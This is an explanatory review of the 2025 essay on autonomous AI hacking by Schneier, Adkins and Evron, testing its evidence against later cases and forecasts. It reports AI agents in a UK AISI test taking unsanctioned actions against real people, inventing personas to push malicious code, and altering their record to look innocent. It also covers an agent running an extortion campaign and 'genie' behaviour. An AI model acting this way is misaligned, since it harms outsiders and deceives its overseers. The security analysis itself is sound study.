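# Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron on autonomous AI hacking

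## What do the authors claim, and what do they mean by autonomous AI hacking?

Autonomous AI hacking is the use of AI agents to break into computer systems with little or no human direction during the attack. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) argued that such agents could give attackers a decisive advantage unless defenders rebuild their work around AI. CSO, a trade magazine for people who run corporate security, published the essay on 8 October 2025.

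Heather Adkins is Google's vice-president of security, and Google builds AI tools that look for flaws in software. In August 2025, she announced the first 20 flaws found by one of those tools, Big Sleep (Çelebi, 2025), and she and her co-authors then cited Big Sleep in the essay. Gadi Evron runs Knostic, a company that sells protection for AI agents and coding assistants. He also led the writing of an April 2026 briefing for security chiefs, to which Adkins and Schneier contributed, as Evron notes in *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"*. Two of the three therefore work for companies that stand to gain from a rush into AI defence, though that doesn't make them wrong.

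Bruce Schneier lectures in public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. He has been writing about machines as hackers since his long essay *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021). He told Berghel (2024), in *Bruce Schneier on AI Security (Interview)*, that he later expanded the essay's argument into a book, *A Hacker's Mind*.

### One break-in and the words for it

Schneier's 2021 essay includes a simple, real intrusion that illustrates most of the vocabulary. In March 2017 the Chinese military broke into Equifax, an American credit bureau, through a vulnerability in Apache Struts, a software package behind the company's complaints website. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner does not want. Modern programs contain hundreds or thousands of bugs, nearly all harmless. A bug counts as a vulnerability only if an attacker can trigger it deliberately and gain something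 by it. The working code or method the attacker uses to do this is an exploit.

From the website, the intruders moved to other parts of the network, where they found usernames and passwords that got them further in. Over four months, they downloaded personal information about 147 million people. Security specialists call a sequence like this, from scouting a target to stealing data or demanding money, an attack chain. Someone has to decide what to try next at each step, and until recently that took a trained person.

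A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. The software's maker has to write the patch, and then every organisation that runs the software has to install it. Until an organisation does, an attacker with an exploit can keep using it there. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch yet, usually because the maker does not know about it.

### From six months to no date

Six weeks before the CSO essay, Adkins and Evron (2025) published a shorter and more alarmed text, *The AI Vulnerability Cataclysm is Coming*, as a LinkedIn post on 27 August. They wrote that the danger was "six months away, but hopefully longer". They feared that AI would exploit flaws faster than any defence could respond, and asked readers to imagine an analyst facing intrusions that each unfold differently, at machine speed.

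They also worried that coding assistants were greatly increasing the amount of software in the world while removing checks on it, so AI was adding vulnerabilities as well as attackers. The October essay does not include this argument.

In the post, Adkins and Evron denied that their message was one of doom, and they conceded that older tools still beat many agents at finding flaws. They meant fuzzing, which feeds a program masses of odd input to see what breaks, and static analysis, which examines code without running it. They did not explain how they arrived at six months. According to *AI at the Gates*, a sympathetic column in the trade press, the two admitted that the timeline was arbitrary, so it is probably best read as "soon".

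Then Schneier joined them, and the number disappeared. In the CSO essay the three authors put no date on anything they expect to happen.

### The argument

The reasoning is spread over several short sections of the essay. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Agents automate the phases of an attack and join them together. The authors list persistence (staying inside a system), obfuscation (disguising malicious code), command-and-control (steering hijacked machines from a distance) and endpoint evasion (slipping past the protective software on individual computers). They add that an agent might look for new vulnerabilities in the middle of an operation, a job that attackers have normally done months ahead.
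2. An agent does not have to beat humans across the board to be useful. It only has to excel in one of four dimensions: speed, scale, scope or sophistication. The authors expect agents to excel in all four eventually.
3. Rare expertise becomes a commodity. Agents cut the skill, cost and time that it takes to find and exploit a flaw, and average criminals gain an outsized advantage.
4. Defenders lose two things they have long relied on. One is the time to patch after a vulnerability becomes known. The other is the protection of withholding details, which works only as long as attackers cannot work out the flaw for themselves.
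5. The balance already favoured attackers, and these changes threaten to tip it completely.

The essay doesn't define the four dimensions, but Schneier explained three of them in 2021, when writing about how computers change hacking in general. Speed can turn a familiar activity into a different one: high-frequency trading is still stock trading, but the people who designed early markets never had it in mind. Scale is about size, since computers let systems grow much larger, and the hacks grow with them. Scope is about reach. Because computers are everywhere, a trick invented in one place may work in many others. Harvard Magazine reported that Schneier had added sophistication by the time of *A Hacker's Mind*.

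The claim that one dimension is enough seems right, and it makes the argument much less dependent on how skilled agents are. A mediocre burglar who can try every door in the country on the same night is a serious problem. The authors are less consistent about sophistication, though their conclusion holds even if the best humans are still better than agents. They write that agents now rival and sometimes surpass elite human hackers, and a few paragraphs later that the most skilled people will probably keep an edge for now.

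Schneier (2026) later developed the point about expertise in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*. In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. The claim involved some bravado, but such attacks did require skill. Later, "script kiddies" ran other people's tools without understanding them, and AI is now making the gap between what people know and what they can do much wider. Schneier's worry is partly moral. He argues that any doctor could poison someone but very few do, because their long training also teaches a code of ethics. People who get the ability without the training are not part of a profession or bound by its norms.

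A reader who commented on that essay fairly objected that a defence that keeps out one script kiddie keeps out all of them, however many there are. That holds when they all run the same tool, but less well for agents that adapt to each target, which Adkins and Evron had described in August.

The conclusion that the balance tips toward attackers is the weakest part of the argument, because everything before it concerns what attackers gain, and the balance also depends on what defenders gain. Adkins and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how far offence and defence will each lend themselves to AI, and they spend much of the essay on defensive uses. If the facts hold, they have shown that attacks are getting cheaper and faster, but not whether defence is doing so at the same rate.

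They also write that attackers may be approaching a "singularity event", a term they never define. Judging by the surrounding sentences, they most plausibly mean a point past which attacks accelerate beyond what defenders can handle, separately or together. In discussions of AI the word usually refers to a runaway loop in which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow, but that meaning is unlikely here, because Schneier (2021) said in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* that he was not assuming anything of the kind. Adkins and Evron wrote in the August post that attackers were "already in their AI singularity moment" and that the defenders' own had not yet begun. If each side can have its own singularity, the word must mean a sudden jump in what that side can do. By October the claim had softened, and the authors were only "potentially" looking at such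 an event.

Near the end they write, "These are all speculations." The line follows their forecasts about defence, but it also covers attacks, because they go on to say that those may not evolve in the ways they fear either. This fits oddly with the first paragraph, where they announce that AI hacking "is going to change everything". The essay combines statements about what agents had already done by the autumn of 2025, which a reader can check, with a guess about where that leads.

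### What "autonomous" covers

In the CSO essay, "autonomous" means that an AI agent does the work, though a person still supplies the motive and gives the order. The authors' examples are a criminal who tells an agent to maximise profit and a government that specifies an attack, down to the need to avoid detection.

In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, Schneier (2026) has since distinguished three kinds of hacking: people attacking AI systems, people attacking with AI's help, and AIs hacking unprompted and without malice. He gave the text as a keynote at DEF CON, the Las Vegas hacker convention, on 7 August 2026 and published it that November. Nearly everything in the CSO essay concerns people using AI, but he considers unprompted hacking by AIs the weirdest of the three and potentially the most destabilising.

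He uses "hack" broadly here to mean anything a system permits that its designers neither expected nor wanted, such as a tax loophole. An AI could therefore hack the tax code or a financial market without breaking into anything, and the people who gave it the task might never find out.

Schneier calls the underlying problem genie behaviour. *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior* (Schneier, 2026) defines it as AI systems completing tasks in ways that their users don't want or intend. The idea goes back to his 2021 essays. In one example, a researcher tried to train a robot vacuum cleaner not to bump into things, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors at the back. Another example was King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Schneier argued that no request is ever complete. People leave out most of the conditions,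 and other people fill them in from common sense.

In 2021 Schneier thought the messiness of real life would delay AI hacking for a while. An AI could only optimise where somebody had put the rules, the goal and the feedback into a form a computer could use, which is why most of his examples came from simulations. Today's agents take goals in plain English, so much of that protection has gone.

In *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, Schneier and Barath Raghavan (2026), his co-author on several of these essays, proposed measuring the gap between what a user asks for and what the AI does. They distinguish two kinds of failure, which can occur in the same task. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted Midas his wish, takes the request literally and produces a bad result, such as changing the user's phone number to stop spam calls. A "golem" genie achieves what the user wanted but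 causes damage along the way, for instance by hacking an airline to book a seat on a full flight.

Genie behaviour doesn't include plain mistakes, such as giving a user second-quarter figures when they asked for the third quarter's. It also doesn't include prompt injection, where an outsider tricks the AI with planted instructions. Schneier and Raghavan insist that genie behaviour belongs to the model together with its harness, the ordinary code around a model that controls which tools it can use and how long it can go without checking back. Engineers can adjust the harness. In *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) point out that filtering requests would not help much, because there is nothing wrong with the requests.

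In July 2026, AI agents being tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), this happened in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge across seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained line of activity by one agent, so they are not independent events. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

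The conditions were unusual in that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In several runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible within the permitted limits. But some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions.

In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) read the prompt AISI had published and concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. That may be true of the rules in the prompt, but GitHub, where much of this took place, confirmed violations of its terms of service. Schneier usually says that AIs behave like genies because they lack context and don't know the limits they are expected to stay within. AISI's report complicates that explanation, because the agent altered its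 earlier activity to look innocent when someone publicly challenged the malicious code. An agent that hides what it has done seems to have some idea of those limits, although AISI could not say how far this one believed that it was all a fictional test.

The press mostly used another image, as in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Schneier dislikes the phrase "going rogue" because it deflects responsibility from the people who prompted the system, who are often the AI companies themselves. He has not been consistent, since he used the phrase in the title of his own post on the AISI incident, and in July he and Raghavan had written that when an AI violates the reasonable meaning of an instruction, the misbehaviour is the AI's and not the user's. The two positions can only just be reconciled, if the July remark is about ordinary customers and the complaint about "rogue" is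 aimed at companies that both build a system and set it running.

Schneier wrote in September 2026 that he was "much more worried about human hackers enhanced with this technology" than about the technology acting by itself.

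## What evidence did the essay rest on, and how far have AI agents come since?

Adkins and colleagues based their claim about AI agents on nine cases from the summer and early autumn of 2025. In those months, they wrote, "hackers proved the concept, industry institutionalized it, and criminals operationalized it." The best-documented cases involve finding flaws, which is just the start of an attack. Only one case, an extortion campaign, shows an AI agent carrying out most of the steps of an attack against real victims.

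### Finding flaws

XBOW is a start-up whose AI tool, also called XBOW, tests websites for security holes. In June 2025 the tool took first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report flaws, often for a reward. TechSpot reported that XBOW's score was nearly 25% above that of its closest human competitor. The leaderboard ranks bug hunters by the number and severity of the flaws they find. A high rank takes many acceptable reports, so a tool that can scan thousands of websites at once has an advantage.

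According to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, the company submitted nearly 1,060 reports. When the post was written, companies had fixed 130 of the flaws and acknowledged another 303, mostly without fixing them. Another 208 reports were duplicates, 209 were "informative" and 36 did not apply. Most of the rest were awaiting a decision. The "over 1,000 new vulnerabilities" in the CSO essay is therefore the number of reports, of which companies had fixed or acknowledged about 41%. That figure is not an accuracy rate, because a duplicate is usually a real flaw that someone else reported first, and some of the "informative" findings fell outside a company's rules. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with XBOW's statement in the same post that the companies confirmed every submission.

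Over 90 days, companies rated 54 of the flaws critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. The flaws included cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets a website to run code in a visitor's browser, and remote code execution, where the attacker runs code on the server itself. One was a previously unknown flaw in a Palo Alto VPN product that affected more than 2,000 machines.

XBOW's staff built the system that picked promising targets, and they sorted out some of the companies' rules by hand. They also reviewed every report before sending it, as HackerOne requires for automated tools. The search itself ran without them. XBOW used separate automated checks to confirm each finding, for example by opening the target page in a browser to see whether the planted code ran. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University professor who works on XBOW, credited its success to checks that do not rely on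 a language model. NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes him warning an audience not to trust language models when they report a vulnerability.

In August the company announced that it had also ranked first worldwide for the second quarter and would stop pursuing the ranking. Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, took the result as proof that AI can perform at the highest level of security research. He also wrote that the tool frees human testers to work on new classes of flaw and on bugs specific to one application, which he said matter most. XBOW mostly didn't do this work, which sounds like what elite hackers do.

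The essay's account of the AI Cyber Challenge is less accurate. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran this two-year contest for systems that find and patch flaws without human help. Adkins and her co-authors wrote that the seven finalists found "54 new vulnerabilities in a target system, in four hours (of compute)". According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), those 54 were among 63 flaws the organisers had planted for the final, and the teams' systems patched 43.

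The flaws were new only in the sense that the organisers wrote most of them by hand, so that the models could not recall the answers from their training data. But there were dozens of targets, drawn from real open-source projects, and the final ran for about 143 hours. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK*, a detailed analysis of the contest, that each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 in language model credits. The essay's figure of four hours may come from press coverage such as Cybersecurity Dive's, which reported that DARPA gave each team four hours of cloud computing time.

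The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, and the systems had patched 11 of them. All 11 were in Java programs, and the systems patched none of the six real flaws in C, according to CyberScoop. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, of which the systems had patched 12.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, not per flaw. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost of one success of any kind: proving that a flaw exists, patching it, assessing a bug report, or linking these together. The teams spent $359,000 in all, which comes to about $5,000 for each of the 54 planted and 18 real flaws, though the total includes seven teams doing the same work.

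Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at Georgia Tech, part of the winning team, ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same programs, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The AI systems found 22 that the fuzzer could not. The language models were useful here because they could read the code, work out what kind of PDF or spreadsheet it expected, and build a valid file that triggered the flaw, which a fuzzer's random input almost never does. In 15 of those 22 cases, the organisers had shown the systems a recent change to the code, which indicated roughly where to look.

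The systems also missed flaws that the fuzzer found, mostly for routine engineering reasons. Two of the top three stopped working partway through the final. Another system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw and then crashed. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three. When the researchers gave a general coding agent the planted flaws to fix, 53 of its patches passed every automatic check, but people who read them found that 20 were wrong.

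Still, the contest is the essay's clearest evidence of autonomy, because nobody could intervene while the systems ran. It provides little evidence about attacking. Teams proved a flaw by supplying an input that made the program misbehave, usually by crashing it, and taking over a computer requires much more than that.

According to the essay, Google announced in August 2025 that its Big Sleep AI had found "dozens of new vulnerabilities", but Adkins's own announcement covered 20. Slashdot's *Google Says Its AI-Based Bug Hunter Found 20 Security Vulnerabilities* noted that they were in widely used open-source software, including the video library FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick. Google rated their possible impact from low to high. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* reported that the tool found and reproduced the flaws without human intervention.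 A human expert then checked them before Google reported them, according to TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues*.

The essay leaves out what is arguably Big Sleep's better result. Google's *A summer of security* describes a critical flaw in SQLite, a very common database program, that only attackers knew about. Google's threat researchers had intelligence pointing to the flaw, Big Sleep located it, and Google had it closed off before anyone could use it. People supplied the tip, but an AI agent found a flaw that mattered to real attackers at the time.

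### From a flaw to an exploit

Adkins and colleagues also mention a research team that reproduced hundreds of vulnerabilities from public information in September 2025. The date and description match *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025), which presents a group of AI agents called CVE-GENIE. The agents read the public record of a known flaw, rebuild the vulnerable software, and write an exploit and a test to confirm that it works. They succeeded with 428 of 841 recent flaws, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 each. For comparison, the researchers cite an earlier project in which people with security expertise spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 flaws in Linux.

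The agents could often see the patch, which shows where the flaw is, and sometimes a published demonstration of the exploit. This helped them a lot, but an attacker has the same help whenever a patch is out and the victim hasn't installed it. The study is therefore the essay's best support for its claim that defenders are losing the time they used to have to patch, even though the agents worked on copies of the software and never attacked a defended network.

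The two hacking tools on the list are weaker evidence. HexStrike-AI lets a language model direct more than 150 specialised agents, and the security company Check Point warned that criminals were trying to use it on newly disclosed flaws. Check Point based this on dark web talk, including boasts that the tool cut the work from days to under ten minutes. Villager, from the Chinese group Cyberspike, combines standard testing software with a DeepSeek model. Straiker's *Cyberspike Villager* reported about 10,000 downloads in two months and a "realistic risk" that criminals would adopt it. Such tools were easy to get, but neither Check Point nor Straiker showed one completing a break-in by itself.

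### Running an attack

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware called LAMEHUG in emails sent to government bodies. The essay says it used a language model "to automate the cyberattack process", which overstates how much it automated. According to SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), the model turned written descriptions into commands, and the program collected basic facts about the computer and copied documents from it. An ordinary script could do the same, but MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026) calls the program the first known malware to query language models during an attack. The Ukrainian team linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group run by Russian special services.

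The extortion campaign is a much more serious case. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin.

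The criminal chose the business model and gave Claude a file of standing instructions. The file set out his preferred methods and how to prioritise targets, and included a cover story that he was an authorised security tester. Claude scanned for ways in, harvested passwords, moved through networks and reworked its malicious software when security programs caught it. It also made decisions that a gang would normally leave to its senior members, such as which data to take and how much money to demand. It then wrote ransom notes with different threats for each victim.

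Anthropic's accounts differ somewhat on how much of this Claude did without the criminal. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, said Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop. The report describes Claude giving "real-time assistance" during break-ins and serving as both consultant and operator, but does not say how often the criminal stepped in. The essay's phrase, "automate the entire cyberattack process", follows Klein's version. In both accounts, one person did what would previously have taken a team, which is the part of the essay's argument that the case supports best.

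The same report covers the essay's remaining case, a ransomware seller who had Claude build the product. Anthropic said that such people had few technical skills but were doing work that once took years of training.

### Did agents rival elite hackers in October 2025?

The essay makes this claim specifically about sophistication, for which it had little evidence. XBOW's rank reflected volume. An ordinary fuzzer could have found more than half of the flaws in DARPA's final. The extortionist's methods worked on about 17 organisations, but nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that a skilled human would have found them difficult.

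Tests from around that time support the same conclusion. The security company Forescout tried 50 AI models in 2025 and found that 55% failed at basic vulnerability research and 93% at developing an exploit. Only three contributed to a reliable working exploit, with a lot of help from the user. NYU Tandon's *AI agents are getting better at writing code* summarised a test by Berkeley researchers in which AI systems found an impressive 15 zero-days across 188 open-source codebases but caught only about 2% of all the flaws.

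The essay was right about speed, scale and cost when it came out, but slightly premature about sophistication. It would have been fairer to say that agents could rival elite hackers in output and occasionally find something the experts had missed.

### Mythos Preview and after

Axios' *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills* (2025) drew on academic studies and industry warnings to report that, by December 2025, fully autonomous AI attacks looked unavoidable. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public because of its hacking ability. The company gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar.

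The largest change was in exploits, where the 2025 evidence had been weakest. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times, compared with twice for its predecessor. The model also helped Firefox's developer, Mozilla, which used a single release, Firefox 150, to fix 271 flaws the model had found. Eight months earlier, DARPA's seven finalists had together found 54 planted flaws.

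Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, a post on his blog that April. But he accepted that the new models could write effective exploits without human involvement and chain several flaws together. They also needed much less supporting software than earlier agents, and sometimes a single prompt was enough.

Schneier questioned whether Mythos Preview was special, because the security company Aisle had found the same vulnerabilities with older, cheaper models that anyone could use. Aisle's result is a good reason not to treat one company's restricted model as the whole problem, but it proves less than it seems to, because Aisle gave its models the relevant pieces of code instead of making them search a whole program. Schneier also pointed out that finding a vulnerability is different from turning it into an attack, and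 the jump in the Firefox test was in the attacks.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reached a similar view in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, its June 2026 review of the public evidence. It judged that the improvement in exploiting flaws was real and about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The same month, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Restricted public access to this level of ability had taken about two months.

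Schneier and David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, raised two further objections. One was that Anthropic had published no false-alarm rate. A list of real flaws is hard to judge without knowing how many wrong reports came with it, because somebody has to read them all. XBOW's breakdown of its 1,060 reports has problems, but it is closer to what they were asking for. Mozilla's 271 fixes are partial evidence, since its developers are unlikely to have fixed flaws that weren't there, but the total leaves out the reports they rejected. Epoch's review did not settle the question either.

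Their other objection was about unfamiliar software, such as the programs inside medical devices. Firefox's code is public, and people have been writing about its flaws for two decades, so success there may not carry over to a device whose code a model has never seen. The AI Cyber Challenge offers a little evidence on both sides. Its systems found a real flaw in an open-source program for converting healthcare data, so AI can find flaws in at least some medical software. But that program's code was public, and it came with testing tools already set up. Zhang and colleagues found that general coding agents wrote bad patches partly because they lacked knowledge of the program's field. To fix one of the flaws, an agent had to understand how a program handled a communication standard for industrial cameras.

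## Will AI favour attackers or defenders?

A software flaw helps whichever side acts on it first, so an AI model that finds hundreds of flaws could help attackers or defenders. The advantage depends on how long attackers can use each flaw. This exposure window runs from the date a working exploit first exists to the date an organisation installs the patch, and AI could change both dates.

Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins, measures something close to the attackers' date. *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026), by the blogger xm4ch1ne, explains that Mandiant's "time-to-exploit" runs from the publication of a patch to the first observed attack. The mean for 2025 was about minus seven days, meaning that the first observed attack came on average a week before the patch, according to Kutscher (2026) in *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's annual report. For the defenders'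 date, xm4ch1ne uses figures from the security testing company Edgescan. Organisations have taken roughly 48 to 76 days on average to fix serious flaws in web applications, and xm4ch1ne projects 55 days for 2026.

Suppose a software maker publishes a patch on 1 June and a company takes 55 days to install it, finishing on 26 July. At Mandiant's mean time-to-exploit, attacks would begin on 25 May, a week before the patch, so the company would be exposed for 62 days. In 2018 the mean was 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, so the same company would have finished eight days before the first attack.

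The example is rough because Edgescan may start counting at a different point from Mandiant, and because an exploit exists for some time before anyone sees it in use. Mandiant's mean also covers only the flaws that attackers went on to exploit, a small minority. But the 2026 edition of the annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) from Verizon, the American telecoms company, found that the average time to patch had grown by almost two weeks, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026).

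A negative time-to-exploit means attackers were using the flaw before the patch came out. The three flaws Mandiant saw attackers exploit most in 2025 were all zero-days. At least two groups used one of them, in Microsoft's SharePoint, before the patches arrived in late July, and at least three more used it afterwards. In *Demystifying AI Exploits*, Czarniak (2026) takes the average of minus seven days to mean that attackers often exploit flaws a week before a patch exists. The average can't show that, because a few long-running zero-days could pull it below zero even if most attacks came after the patch.

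In the example, the company would still have been exposed for a week if it had patched on the day of release. Only the maker could have prevented that week of exposure, by finding the flaw before the attackers did, but the company could have avoided the other 55 days.

### Schneier's five unknowns

In October 2025 Schneier and his co-authors warned that AI might tip the scales completely towards attackers. Six months later he was less sure. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, deliberately took an optimistic view of AI's progress and asked what security would look like if AI wrote much of the world's software on demand. He named five things that nobody yet knows:

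1. How well AI can find flaws in commercial software when the source code is secret. Schneier expects it to manage soon with just a copy of the finished product. That would help attackers, above all against connected devices and old industrial equipment, where the software tends to be poor or outdated.
2. How good AI will get at writing secure code. It was bad at this in April 2026, partly because it had learned from so much insecure code. Reliably secure code would be an enormous advantage for defenders.
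3. How quickly AI can produce reliable patches, and how quickly customers can install them. Large organisations test updates first because a bad one can break their systems. If AI can write the patch and try it out on a replica of the system, defenders gain. Otherwise attackers keep their window.
4. How plentiful flaws are, how easy they are to find, and how well attackers coordinate. If most flaws are obvious, defenders can clear them out. Subtle ones cost more to find, and an attacker can spread that cost over many victims. Defenders can only do the same if they share what they find.
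5. Whether attackers can manipulate the defenders' own AI, for example through prompt injection. This one can only help attackers, and Schneier doubts that anyone will ever fully solve it.

He thinks on-demand software mostly helps defenders. An attacker usually can't get a copy of a program that an AI wrote for one office, and a flaw in it exposes only that office. Defenders lose this advantage if people put such programs in shared libraries, where attackers can download them too.

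The unknown about patching probably matters most, because it determines how long systems stay exposed after a flaw becomes public. It is also the unknown that better models alone are least able to resolve. A reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that organisations under strict safety rules cannot install patches as soon as they get them, and that those rules will take years to change.

### Defence wins, but later

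Schneier wrote on his blog, Schneier on Security, on 13 April that defenders had the advantage for now, because their AI only needs to find a flaw, while an attacker's must also build an exploit. He expected this advantage to shrink as more powerful models became public. A month later he wrote in The Guardian that "finding and exploiting is easier than finding and fixing", which seems to contradict his earlier post.

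He didn't explain the difference. Just before his statement in May, he had been discussing systems that nobody can patch or that nobody bothers to patch, so "fixing" there probably includes installing the repair on every machine. If so, both statements can be true. The lead may also have shrunk in the meantime, since AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on general release, was about as good as Mythos Preview at finding flaws.

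Schneier gave his most useful answer between those two pieces, in an essay with Raghavan that he reprinted in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram* (Schneier, 2026). They rejected the idea that AI hacking would create a permanent imbalance, and sorted systems by whether their owners can verify a flaw and patch it. Both are easy for phones, browsers and standard web applications in the cloud. Anyone can find and confirm flaws in household appliances and industrial equipment, but patching them is difficult or impossible. In large cloud platforms, thousands of services interact, so it is hard to tell whether a flaw that an AI spots in the code is real.

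Schneier and Raghavan concluded that defence would win "eventually, probably", perhaps after a few years of constant hacks. The day after the essay appeared on his blog, Schneier wrote that Mozilla was right to see its Firefox results as good news for defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Firefox meets that condition, but a networked electrical transformer probably doesn't.

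In July Schneier turned to the attackers, who can now hack without being skilled. He thinks nobody can keep this ability from them for long. AI companies can train their models to refuse, or to report malicious users, but people can run open models on their own computers without either safeguard. He thinks reporting might delay the problem by a few months. Developers also cannot remove the dangerous knowledge, because a model needs it to repair code. He expects "increased volatility", with people using AI to do both wonderful and horrible things.

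Anthropic's investigators found some evidence for this over a year of studying real attacks that used AI. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) report patterns that cast doubt on the usual way of judging how dangerous attackers are, which is by their technical sophistication or range of techniques.

Schneier has mostly extended his forecast further into the future. He still expects the near future to be bad, as he did in October 2025. The October essay left open how far attack and defence would each benefit from AI, but by late April he was willing to guess that defence would eventually have the advantage. His "few years" looks optimistic for the systems he worries about most, since cars and electrical transformers stay in service much longer than that.

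Google executives have described a similar path. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects a "critical window of risk", after which code will be harder to exploit than ever. He runs the part of Google that sells security products, so he has a commercial interest in both predictions.

Adkins has also changed her timeline. On the Google Cloud Security podcast, in remarks the press reported in January 2026, she said that criminals were using AI for small jobs such as polishing phishing emails. She expected somebody to eventually join the pieces into a complete attack kit, though probably not for a few years, according to ThreatCluster's *AI-powered cyberattack kits are 'just a matter of time,' warns Google exec*. She most feared a model that could be told to hack any company and have full control of a machine there a week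 later. If that happened, she expected "a slow ramp over the six to 18 months". It isn't clear whether she meant the months after the podcast or after the arrival of such a model.

She also thought the change might feel less shocking because defenders were adopting the same tools. Her worst case was a worm that spread ransomware by itself, but she could equally imagine one that caused panic but little damage, or one that an altruist released to patch everyone's bugs. This view is much calmer than the August 2025 LinkedIn post.

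### Was it six months?

The six months in that post ran out at the end of February 2026. The best evidence in the post's favour was a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025, within weeks of the post, and disclosed in November. A group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at a handful of decisions. But the group got into only a few of its targets, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

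The first confirmed zero-day exploit that criminals had built with AI became public in May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source, web-based system administration tool. Google's threat researchers were highly confident that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The code had a tidy textbook style and included a made-up severity score.

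The flaw was a logic error. The program enforced the login check, but its developers had also written an exception that contradicted it. The Next Web explained that fuzzers miss this sort of error because they look for crashes, while a language model can infer what the developer meant to do. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google got the flaw fixed first. Mistakes in the criminals' code would probably have hampered them anyway.

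In October 2026 the makers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, rushed out fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had used OpenAI and Google models to help find them. Word leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organisations that temporarily restricted access to their sites. Five days after the fixes, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). In this case AI helped defenders find the flaws first, and the danger came from the delay between the news getting out and sites installing the fixes.

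The six-month forecast was close on what AI would be able to do. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, with its working exploits, a little over seven months after the post. But Adkins and Evron also feared attacks too fast for any defence, and that was wrong. In the cases through October 2026, defenders have been under strain but still able to respond.

### Faster attacks, and how much of that is AI

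Attackers got faster over these years, but the evidence doesn't support attributing all of it to AI. In Verizon's 2026 report, software flaws were the way in for 31% of breaches and overtook stolen passwords for the first time. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) also describes AI as speeding attacks up "from months to hours". But the incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes, so they provide almost no evidence about the period the forecast covered. Verizon's researchers also attributed the change more to slow patching than to AI, according to CPO Magazine. Mandiant saw no such change, as exploits had been the most common way in for six years running in its investigations.

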